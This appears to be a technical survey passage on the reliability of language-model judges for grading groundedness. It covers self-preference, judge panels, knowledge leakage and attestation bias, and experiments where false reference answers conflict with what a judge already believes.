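*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found closer agreement between judges and people on claims from AI search answers. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95 percent of claims, and Gemini flagged all 46 claims that this annotator considered unsupported. Agreement with a second annotator, who labelled different claims, was 80 to 90 percent. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, while Grok missed 14 that the annotator rejected. The researchers balanced the samples using Gemini's verdicts, which may have left out difficult cases and favoured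 Gemini.

A judge's average grade can be close to the average from people even when the two often disagree on individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 graded a university policy assistant's answers for groundedness on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.63 from people and 1.67 from GPT-5.4, but Cohen's kappa for the individual answers was only 0.40. A judge like this might be adequate for tracking a system's average quality but not for deciding which answers to withhold.

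### Judges grading their own model's answers

Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies partly because models tend to rate their own answers higher than other models' answers. In their results, the average increase was 3.23 percent. This raw comparison can't fully separate favouritism from quality, since a model's own answers may be better grounded.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026) avoid this problem in *Eval-Pair Matrix* by comparing different judges on the same answer. They changed one important fact in the source passages for each of 300 questions. In one example, a 48 percent rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35 percent rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and then all three judged every answer against the original passages. The main analysis covers the 275 questions whose alterations passed every validation check.

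When an answer followed the altered passages, the judges caught the error 84.6 percent of the time. On answers that included the false claim, judges flagged their own model's answers 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two judges did, a difference that chance could easily explain. That average may combine opposite tendencies. Gemini was 6 points stricter towards its own model, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 were each almost 4 points more lenient towards theirs, though chance could explain either of those two results.

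The experiment used clear contradictions, which leave little room for favouritism. Self-preference seems to be larger when the criterion is subjective. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on general qualities such as naturalness and truthfulness. In nine of the twelve combinations tested, judges favoured answers from their own model family by 5 to 11 points. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found comparatively little bias on the more verifiable criteria in HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Groundedness is fairly verifiable, so self-preference is probably a smaller problem for it than the false passes and false fails that every judge makes.

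### Combining several judges

If three judges each had a 30 percent chance of missing an unsupported claim, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would miss it 21.6 percent of the time. In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. Among the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, when one was wrong on a comparison, another was also wrong 69 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent across all comparisons. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

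Panels of judges have had mixed results when grading against documents. Xu and colleagues found that panels of three judges rarely beat their strongest member. On FaithBench, o3-mini alone reached 84.0 percent balanced accuracy with marked examples, while a majority vote that included it reached 80.2 percent. A different panel helped on RAGTruth's summaries, where Tamber and colleagues report 88.0 percent for the majority vote and 84.9 percent for its best member.

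Anyone building an ordinary grading system therefore has reason to test whether a panel grades better than its best judge alone before paying for the others. A public leaderboard has a stronger reason to use several judges, because it also ranks some of the models that act as judges.

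## How a judge's background knowledge enters the verdict

Knowledge leakage can make a judge pass an unsupported claim or fail a supported one. The judge may pass "named after Gustave Eiffel" because the claim matches its background knowledge, and fail "opened in 1887" because the year contradicts that knowledge. The table compares the correct grades with those of a judge that ignores the leaflet and recalls every fact correctly.

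| Claim | Correct grade | Grade from memory |
|---|---|---|
| "has three visitor levels" | pass | pass |
| "opened in 1887" | pass | fail |
| "named after Gustave Eiffel" | fail | pass |
| "stands in Berlin" | fail | fail |
| "opened in 1889" | fail | pass |
| "has five visitor levels" | fail | fail |

A judge that relies on memory grades only three of the six claims correctly. It does much better on most test sets because their documents conflict with real-world facts far less often.

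### Why ordinary test sets hide leakage

Most documents are accurate, so most supported claims are also true, and a judge that relies on memory passes them for the wrong reason. It also fails many unsupported claims for the wrong reason, because they happen to be false. If a share $t_s$ of the supported claims and a share $t_u$ of the other claims are true, a judge with perfect recall that never opens the documents has a balanced accuracy of

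$$\frac{t_s + (1 - t_u)}{2}.$$

Suppose that 98 percent of supported claims are true and 10 percent of unsupported claims are, the second figure being roughly what Maynez and colleagues found for extrinsic hallucinations in older summaries. The judge would then score 94 percent without reading the documents, while the best average on LLM-AggreFact is 78.7 percent. Real models don't have perfect recall, and the unsupported claims of newer models are probably true more often, but a high score doesn't prove that a judge read the documents. When $t_s$ and $t_u$ are equal, as in the six claims about the tower, a judge relying on memory scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. A test for leakage should therefore have the same share of true claims among the supported and the unsupported ones.

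Models can judge many claims correctly from memory alone. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 out of 100 on nine sets of claims without seeing any documents. Its scores ranged from 62.8 on a multilingual set to 99.5 on a set called Cities. These tests measure whether claims are true, not whether supplied documents support them, but a judge could also score well from memory on a grounding test if the true claims are usually the supported ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of methods for detecting hallucinations, argues more generally that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark used to test it.

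### The random-premise experiment

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, introduced the term "attestation bias" for a model's tendency to accept a conclusion because its training text attests to it, whatever the premise. They tested Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B on Levy/Holt, a dataset of short premises and conclusions, which correspond to the supplied context and the claim. Each premise and its conclusion mention the same two entities, so only the rest of the wording determines whether one follows from the other. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", but not the reverse.

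The experiment had three steps:

1. The model saw the conclusion alone, such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas", and answered whether it was true, false or unknown. The researchers counted it as attested if the model answered "true".
2. They replaced the wording between the names in the premise with a random alternative. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail the conclusion.
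3. The model decided whether the new premise entailed the conclusion. The correct answer was nearly always no, so a yes was a false pass.

GPT-3.5 wrongly answered yes for 41.3 percent of the attested conclusions, those it already held true, and for 18.8 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Neither of these two models had been trained after pretraining, so the bias must arise during pretraining. A manual check found that 9.6 percent of the random premises entailed the conclusion by accident, so a few of the yes answers were correct.

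Memory doesn't explain every false pass, because GPT-3.5 also accepted almost a fifth of the conclusions it didn't hold true.

The shortcut often works because a false conclusion can't follow from a true premise, which may be why models learn it. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes use of the bias by having a model rewrite a premise into alternatives attested in its training data, then combining the model's answers about them.

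### Names as keys to stored facts

In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues changed only the names in each pair. The correct answers stayed the same, because "exports tons of" entails "exports" whoever does the exporting. The table gives recall, the percentage of valid conclusions that each model accepted.

| Names | Example premise | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
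| Type labels | location X exports tons of food Y | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare names | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common names | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

GPT-3.5's recall fell from 92.3 to 55.3 percent when common names replaced the original ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that names act as "indices" to memory. The model accepts a conclusion about "India" and "rice" partly because the two words together retrieve a stored fact. It rejects a conclusion about "Helsinki" and "Granny Smith", even though the conclusion plainly follows, because no stored fact matches. Common names lowered recall more than rare ones in all three models, perhaps because the training data contains more text about Helsinki that doesn't fit the claim.

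In the same study, models did much worse when memory pointed to the wrong answer. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that relies on memory also says yes, because it remembers that Google owns YouTube. "Google owns YouTube" doesn't entail "Google bought YouTube", since a company can own something it didn't buy, but the model would still say yes because the conclusion is true. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where memory pointed to the correct answer and 10.8 on pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5.

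Memory probably caused only part of that drop. When type labels such as "person X" replaced the names, GPT-3.5 had almost no stored facts to use, but its score still fell from 67.1 to 18.8, so the second group of pairs was probably harder for other reasons too. The drop was also smaller on RTE-1, an older dataset with more varied sentences, where GPT-3.5 fell from 84.6 to 47.5 and PaLM from 87.1 to 83.4.

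If names prompt judges to recall stored facts, background knowledge should affect verdicts most for famous people and settled science, and least for private or recent documents. Several later results fit this prediction. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges deliberately false reference answers. Most judges made the most errors on science questions, and all of them did worse when the false answer named a famous person instead of an obscure one. By contrast, *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), which used claims drawn from large statistical tables, concluded that the stored knowledge of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B contributed almost nothing to its results.

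A private document can still contain well-known names. For example, a confidential report on a large, famous company isn't in the judge's training data, but the company's name is, and seeing it could lead the judge to recall outdated facts about revenue or staff.

In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) had a newer model, Qwen3-14B, label 2,554 real claims as true or false from memory, first with names included and then with them masked. The model correctly labelled 42.1 percent of the true claims with names and 13.1 percent without them. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 67.8 percent, because the model also labelled fewer false claims as true when names were masked, and about two thirds of all the claims were false.

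Some of that drop may reflect missing information. For example, masking changed the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine into a claim that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person, because the masking tool mistook the disease for a person. Nobody could verify the masked claim, so "false" is a reasonable answer. However, results moved the opposite way for a control model whose training data ended before the events, which suggests that memory also contributed to the drop.

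### Newer models

The three models that McKenna and colleagues tested are long superseded. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, repeated the random-premise test on four later ones. They measured attestation bias as a difference in percentage points:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{attested}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not attested}).$$

For GPT-3.5, the difference between the earlier figures is 22.5 points (41.3 − 18.8). The later models did no better overall, although the two studies used slightly different procedures.

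| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 |

All four models also did worse with common names than with rare ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias but lowered every model's score on the original Levy/Holt pairs. The reasoning itself can also be biased. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that worked through an invalid argument and called it valid because the conclusion was plausible.

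Stronger models seem to separate belief from logic much better. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, "things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore cars have engines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. The researchers compared accuracy on syllogisms where belief and logic agree with accuracy where they conflict. The difference was only 0.9 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B.

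The large differences are misleading, because the two groups of syllogisms had different mixes of answers. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the first group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the second. A model that called everything invalid would score 78 percent on the first group and 26 percent on the second, a "belief bias" of 52 points without using any beliefs. More generally, if a model accepts a share *r* of valid syllogisms and rejects a share *s* of invalid ones, regardless of content, the expected difference is

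$$\left(\tfrac{64}{82} - \tfrac{20}{78}\right)(s - r) \approx 0.52\,(s - r).$$

Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16 percent of valid syllogisms, which accounts for about 43 points of its 46.9-point difference. Across all 14 models, this imbalance accounts for about 7 points of the average 10.8-point difference. The results for the Gemini models and gpt-oss-20b are more reliable, because models that are right more than 99 percent of the time can show little bias.

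These results don't show that the same models would be free of leakage as judges, because grading a long document is harder than checking three short sentences. But Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in judges, with GPT-5 losing much less accuracy than older models when the reference answer was false. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Whether factuality metrics read the source

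*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six automatic methods that score whether a summary is consistent with its source. Five, including MiniCheck, were built for this purpose, and the sixth was a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

All six methods did worse on examples that surface features such as word overlap can't settle, which were identified from the mistakes of a simple classifier trained on those features. Several specialised methods gave a summary a higher score when stock phrases with no content were added to it, and the increase was often larger than the one from switching to a more accurate summarizer. GPT-4o-mini was hardly affected by these phrases, and it reliably scored corrected summaries above faulty ones.

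GPT-4o-mini showed a weakness as a judge when the source document was wrong. Ramprasad and Wallace tested it with ConflictBank, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia, false versions of those facts, and documents rewritten to agree with the false versions. The model scored one supported and one unsupported summary for each document.

| Document | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported summary scored higher |
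|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | true | false | 0.2% |
| Altered | false | true | 3.1% |

For the leaflet, the second row would compare "opened in 1887" with "opened in 1889". The average gap between the supported and unsupported scores was also significantly smaller for altered documents.

GPT-4o-mini still followed the altered document in most cases, so memory influenced its scores but didn't determine them. But the 3.1 percent counts only cases where the judge scored the two answers in the wrong order. If it gave "opened in 1887" 60 out of 100 and "opened in 1889" 55, the order would be right, but a pass mark of 50 would pass both answers and a pass mark of 70 would fail both. The rate of wrong pass-or-fail verdicts could therefore be higher.

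### Other explanations for the same errors

A single wrong verdict can't show that a judge relied on memory. A judge might pass "named after Gustave Eiffel" for several other reasons.

A judge's tendency to say yes can look like reliance on background knowledge. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high school students. They accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Memorised facts are an unlikely cause, because the judges were assessing comments on students' own code. The syllogisms show that a tendency to say no can also look like reliance on belief.

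A judge may fail the claim "opened in 1887" because it overlooked the line with the year. Such weak reading can't fully explain the errors that Lee and colleagues found, because judges followed a replaced reference answer almost perfectly when it matched what they would have answered themselves. The study's reference answers were also short, which made them hard to overlook. Missed passages are a more likely cause of errors in a 100-page contract.

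**Word frequency.** Models tend to accept a conclusion whose verb is more common than the premise's. This tendency also comes from training, but it doesn't depend on stored facts about anyone. McKenna and colleagues found that it made false passes 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely, even with the names masked. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) reports the same tendency in newer models. Llama-3-70B scored 84.3 out of 100 on pairs that fit the pattern and 70.6 on pairs that went against it. The tendency often leads to the right answer because general words are more common than specific ones. For example, whispering to someone entails talking to them, and "talk" is the more common verb.

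Some judge prompts allow outside knowledge. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, prompts its judge to assess each claim against the context "and general knowledge". Under that prompt, the judge is correct to pass "named after Gustave Eiffel" even if the context doesn't say so. *RankJudge* doesn't go as far, but it allows reasonable inferences and leaves the judge to decide which ones are reasonable. A developer should check what the rubric allows before blaming a verdict on leaked background knowledge.

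Adding a false claim on the same subject helps distinguish between these explanations. The leaflet supports neither of the first two claims below, and only one of them is true.

| Explanation | "named after Gustave Eiffel" | "named after Victor Hugo" | "opened in 1887" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct grades) | fail | fail | pass |
| Knowledge leakage | pass | fail | fail |
| Habit of saying yes | pass | pass | pass |
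| Habit of saying no | fail | fail | fail |
| Weak reading | errors unrelated to truth | errors unrelated to truth | errors unrelated to truth |
| Rubric allows general knowledge | pass | fail | depends on the rubric |

Over many claims, a developer can measure leakage towards false passes as

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsupported, true}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsupported, false}).$$

A judge's general tendency to pass claims raises both rates, so it mostly cancels out. The corresponding measure for false fails is the rate at which the judge fails false claims that the documents support, minus the rate at which it fails true claims that the documents support. Both measures work only if the true and false claims are otherwise similar, for example in length and wording.

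Another check is to replace the document with an uninformative sentence. A judge should then mark every factual claim as unsupported. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) used "Something is happening" as the premise to measure how often models could guess the label from the conclusion alone. A less drastic version removes only the supporting passages, and *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that verdicts often stayed the same. Both checks also require comparing true and false claims, because a judge that accepts every claim would also accept claims without evidence.

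On FaithBench, FaithJudge's pass rate was 41 percentage points higher for summaries with benign additions than for those with unwanted errors. A general tendency to say yes can't explain a gap that large. The judge may have used background knowledge to accept the benign additions, but some of them are common-sense inferences, which it could have accepted without recalling any particular fact. Replacing the names in the articles and summaries with invented ones would help separate the two explanations, because common-sense inferences would still hold but the judge would have no stored facts about the invented people and places.

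## When the supplied text contradicts what the judge believes

When a document agrees with a judge's background knowledge, the verdict is the same whichever one the judge uses. Lee and colleagues therefore tested cases where the two disagree. They gave judges a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer that was sometimes deliberately false, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The reference serves as the supplied document, so the judge should accept a candidate that matches it even when both are false, just as it should pass "opened in 1887" when the leaflet gives that year.

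### The swapped-reference experiment

The questions came from four public sets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (questions about people and other entities), SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (questions sorted by how often their answers change). Lee and colleagues used 452 questions from FreshQA and about 1,000 from each of the others. They prepared and graded each question in three steps:

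1. They replaced the original reference with a false one. In a random swap, the false reference is the answer to a different question in the same set, usually of the same type, such as another person's name.
2. GPT-4o wrote two candidate answers as full sentences, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference.
3. The judge graded both candidates against the original reference, then both against the swapped one.

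People checked the swaps and the candidates. The thirteen judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, and all used the grading prompt from SimpleQA.

One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped reference is Bing Russell, an American actor.

| Reference | Candidate answer | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|
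| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct |

Grading these pairs requires no knowledge of the book, because the judge only has to compare two names. But on the last pair, a judge that wrote out its reasoning wrote that the reference was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and it marked the candidate incorrect even though the candidate matched the reference.

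For each kind of reference, half of the candidates match, so a judge's accuracy (ACC) is the same as its balanced accuracy. The accuracy gap is the difference between the two conditions:

$$\text{gap} = \text{ACC}_{\text{original}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{swapped}}.$$

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. The table gives results for random swaps on the science questions. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B is trained to write out its reasoning before it answers.

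| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 |

With false references, GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen-3-30B did no better than chance. The gaps were smaller on PopQA, where GPT-4o lost 27.1 points. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because most PopQA questions are "who" questions, so a swapped name still makes a sensible answer.

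### Which mistakes the judges made

A judge that graded from memory alone would reject the Bing Russell answer and accept the Shere Khan answer, and would get both wrong. So an accuracy near 50 percent doesn't mean that a judge graded this way. When a judge knows the right answer and receives a false reference, its accuracy depends on how it combines the two.

| What the judge requires of an answer | Answer matching the false reference | True answer | Accuracy |
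|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference | accepts | rejects | 100% |
| Agreement with memory | rejects | accepts | 0% |
| Agreement with both | rejects | rejects | 50% |
| Agreement with either | accepts | accepts | 50% |

In the detailed results for science questions with random swaps, different judges failed in different ways. With the original references, each of these judges made each kind of error less than 15 percent of the time.

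| Judge | Wrongly rejected the answer matching the false reference | Wrongly accepted the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 7.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o rejected about 86 percent of the candidates whether or not they matched the reference, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own memory. As a groundedness judge, it would fail both "opened in 1887" and "opened in 1889". The small Qwen reasoning model usually accepted both answers, so it would pass both. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to grading from memory, and their accuracy fell well below 50 percent.

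The remaining errors of the reasoning models and GPT-5 are mostly false passes. A developer who tested such a judge only on false claims that the documents support would therefore miss most of its leakage, so the test also needs true claims that the documents contradict.

### Whether better models avoid the problem

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness doesn't disappear as judges become more capable, and call it a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their main evidence is that larger models often had larger gaps. The table gives the gaps on science questions with random swaps.

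| Model family | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.3 (7B) | 57.6 (72B) |
| Qwen 3 | 44.3 (4B) | 49.3 (30B) |
| Qwen 3, reasoning versions | 40.0 (4B) | 13.8 (30B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 48.0 (8B) | 41.1 (70B) |
| GPT | 48.7 (GPT-4o) | 2.3 (GPT-5) |

These results support the narrower conclusion that size alone doesn't solve the problem. A larger model has learned more facts that can conflict with the reference, and it doesn't necessarily follow instructions better. But among the reasoning versions of Qwen 3, the larger model's gap was about a third of the smaller one's, and GPT-5's gap was about a twentieth of GPT-4o's. The training seems to matter, because prompting GPT-4o to reason before grading widened its gap on these questions.

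Even GPT-5's error rate on the science questions roughly doubled with false references, from 2.4 to 4.7 percent. When Lee and colleagues swapped in a different type of answer, such as a place for a "who" question, GPT-5's accuracy on NQ-Open fell from 89.3 to 77.2 percent.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and stronger models have followed. The best current judges may rarely have this problem with short reference answers, but it still matters to anyone who uses a cheaper judge or turns reasoning off to save money.

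### Evidence that belief causes the errors

To test whether the judges' beliefs caused the gap, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly. When a judge's answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost vanished, so replacing a reference doesn't cause errors by itself.

That result has another possible explanation, because a model's own wrong answer usually makes more sense than a random name. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 write plausible false answers, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes, and kept only those that none of the thirteen judges believed. GPT-4o's gap on NQ-Open was 13.0 points with these plausible swaps and 37.3 with random ones. Absurdity therefore seems to account for much of the gap, but disbelief still lowers accuracy when the false reference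 sounds reasonable.

The gap stayed near zero when the swapped reference matched the judge's answer and the original reference contradicted it. If belief alone decided the verdict, the gap should have reversed. Perhaps judges are less confident in their wrong answers, or recognise the right answer when they see it.

The gap was also larger for better-known facts. All the judges had larger gaps when the false answer named one of the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views than when it named one of the 50 with the fewest. A model has a lot of background knowledge about Dwayne Johnson, including that he didn't star in *The Elephant Man*, but it has less that would rule out an obscure person. Similarly, on FreshQA the gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, for which a model's background knowledge is less reliable.

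The judges' written reasoning supports this. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which a judge graded correctly at first but wrongly when told to reason. In all 50, the judge's reasoning shows that it overrode the reference with outside knowledge. These cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose them from the judge's errors.

A judge's beliefs can affect other kinds of grading too. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that rate how persuasive a text is. In 88 percent of the failures they analysed, the judge inflated its rating depending on what it already believed. They found the same weakness when judges graded essays and debates.

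### How far the result extends to documents

The experiment covers only short reference answers, and Lee and colleagues say it doesn't establish that judges fail the same way on summaries or fact verification. A long document could make leakage worse, because the judge may overlook the relevant line and rely on background knowledge instead. It could also reduce leakage, because several paragraphs that all give 1887 may be more convincing than the date alone.

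The random swaps are also much stranger than most mistakes in real documents. A leaflet might get a date wrong by two years, but it is unlikely to name an actor as Mowgli's enemy. The plausible swaps are therefore a better guide to how a judge would treat the leaflet. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's gap on science questions was 22.0 points, compared with 48.7 with random swaps, and GPT-5's was about 1.

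Such errors may be rare in ordinary grading, where the references are correct. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which was meant to ask who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate answer was instead that the two children have no names, and the judge ignored the reference and accepted this based on its own knowledge.

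An experiment with longer material, reported in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), found a much weaker effect. Nine models turned small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some sets were accurate, and others contained names, dates or places swapped in from elsewhere. Judges then scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the supplied facts. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored texts based on false facts only 0.05 points lower than texts based on accurate ones, and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored them 0.18 points lower.

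Those differences could come from the writing models as well as the judges, so Kochelka and colleagues compared Kimi's scores with human scores for 648 of the texts. Kimi scored texts higher than the human annotators did, by 0.35 points for accurate facts and 0.16 points for false ones. It therefore favoured accurate facts by about 0.19 points more than people did. Leakage would produce a difference in this direction, though the effect is small.

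The judges may have had few prior beliefs that these facts could contradict. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify the sentences, Kimi labelled 44 percent of those based on accurate facts as counterfactual, and DeepSeek labelled 45 percent of those based on false facts as factual. Neither judge was harsher than people on sentences it had labelled counterfactual. The weak effect is therefore consistent with the results for obscure names in the swapped-reference experiment, and it doesn't show that Kimi would ignore its memory of a well-known subject such as the Eiffel Tower.

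The writing models still made some errors when the supplied text contradicted famous facts. Llama 4 Scout was given a text that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but it wrote the real year, 1620. A judge that relied on the same background knowledge would probably grade that sentence as grounded.

The study also shows how a judge's bias can distort research on other models. A researcher who used only DeepSeek as the judge would have found a penalty for false facts three to four times as large as with Kimi, and might have attributed it to the writing models resisting those facts. DeepSeek agreed with human scores less than Kimi did on new examples, with a weighted kappa of 0.35 compared with 0.71.

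### PAVE and the beliefs of fact-checkers

PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation) tests the same conflict but scores it differently. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as verifiers, which decide whether a claim is true or false. They took claims from the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and Snopes, and from a collection of claims about numbers.

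Each model first judged every claim several times without evidence. Sun and colleagues counted it as confident if it gave the same verdict every time and as uncertain otherwise. This sorts the claims for each model into four groups: confident and correct, confident and wrong, uncertain and correct, and uncertain and wrong. The model then received evidence that opposed its first verdict:

- If the first verdict was correct, the evidence was false. GPT-4o had either replaced names and other details in real evidence or written a misleading passage. The persistence rate is the share of verdicts that stayed correct.
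- If the first verdict was wrong, the evidence was accurate. The correction rate is the share of verdicts that became correct.

The table gives both rates for claims on which the models were confident. The last two columns are averages calculated from them. Both averages count correction as a success. The fact-checking average also counts persistence as a success, while the evidence-following average counts it as a failure, as a groundedness test would.

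| Verifier | Persistence | Correction | Fact-checking average | Evidence-following average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 71.7% | 40.8% | 56% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% | 50% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 26.4% | 49% | 27% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 24.7% | 32% | 42% |
| Llama3-8B | 30.0% | 30.8% | 30% | 50% |

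DeepSeek-v3 scored highest at fact-checking but second-lowest at following the evidence. Llama3-8B, which scored lowest at fact-checking, was the best at following the evidence. A developer who chooses a groundedness judge by its fact-checking score could therefore pick one of the least suitable models.

All seven models corrected a larger share of their wrong verdicts when they were uncertain than when they were confident. DeepSeek-v3 corrected 67.0 percent when it was uncertain and 40.8 percent when it was confident, but for Mistral-7B the difference was less than one percentage point.

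Sun and colleagues also tested claims about events after the models' training data ended, again using only claims that the model had judged wrongly. With accurate evidence, Llama3-8B corrected 94.8 percent of its confident errors, compared with 30.8 percent on the older claims. But Phi-4 corrected only 24.4 percent, compared with 42.8 percent on the older claims, so a model won't necessarily follow a document because it is recent. Every recent claim was true, so a model that tends to answer "support" would also do well on this test.

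The evidence-following averages are only a rough guide to how these models would grade groundedness. The verifiers had to choose between "support" and "refute", so they couldn't report that the evidence didn't settle the claim. Real evidence from the web is often incomplete, which may explain why several models followed fabricated evidence more often than accurate evidence. When people checked 100 fabricated examples, they found that 88 gave the misleading signal Sun and colleagues intended.

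The prompt gives a stronger reason to doubt that these rates show leakage. It told the models to decide "based on the provided information and your internal knowledge", so a verifier that used its memory was following instructions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that such wording can change a model's behaviour almost completely. Gemini nearly always followed a document that contradicted an earlier answer attributed to the model, but did so only 11.8 percent of the time when the prompt asked for its own knowledge. In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2 percent of the time when a single message contained both the earlier answer and the document, and 84.0 percent of the time when the conflict developed over several messages.

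### Why fact-checking and groundedness grading reward opposite behaviour

A fact-checker decides whether a claim is true, and a document is only one piece of evidence about that. Suppose a fact-checker is 99 percent sure that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and gives 1887 the remaining 1 percent. Suppose also that a leaflet would print 1887 with probability 0.95 if that were the true year, and with probability 0.05 if the true year were 1889. After reading a leaflet that gives 1887, the fact-checker should put the probability of 1887 at

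$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16.$$

The fact-checker should still reject "opened in 1887", because its background knowledge is stronger evidence than the leaflet. A verifier that accepted every document would repeat any error or lie in its search results, so Sun and colleagues are right to count resistance as a success.

A groundedness judge should ignore both how confident it is that 1889 is correct and how reliable the leaflet is. If it relies on its own belief instead of the leaflet, it fails an answer that used the leaflet correctly and may pass one that ignored it.

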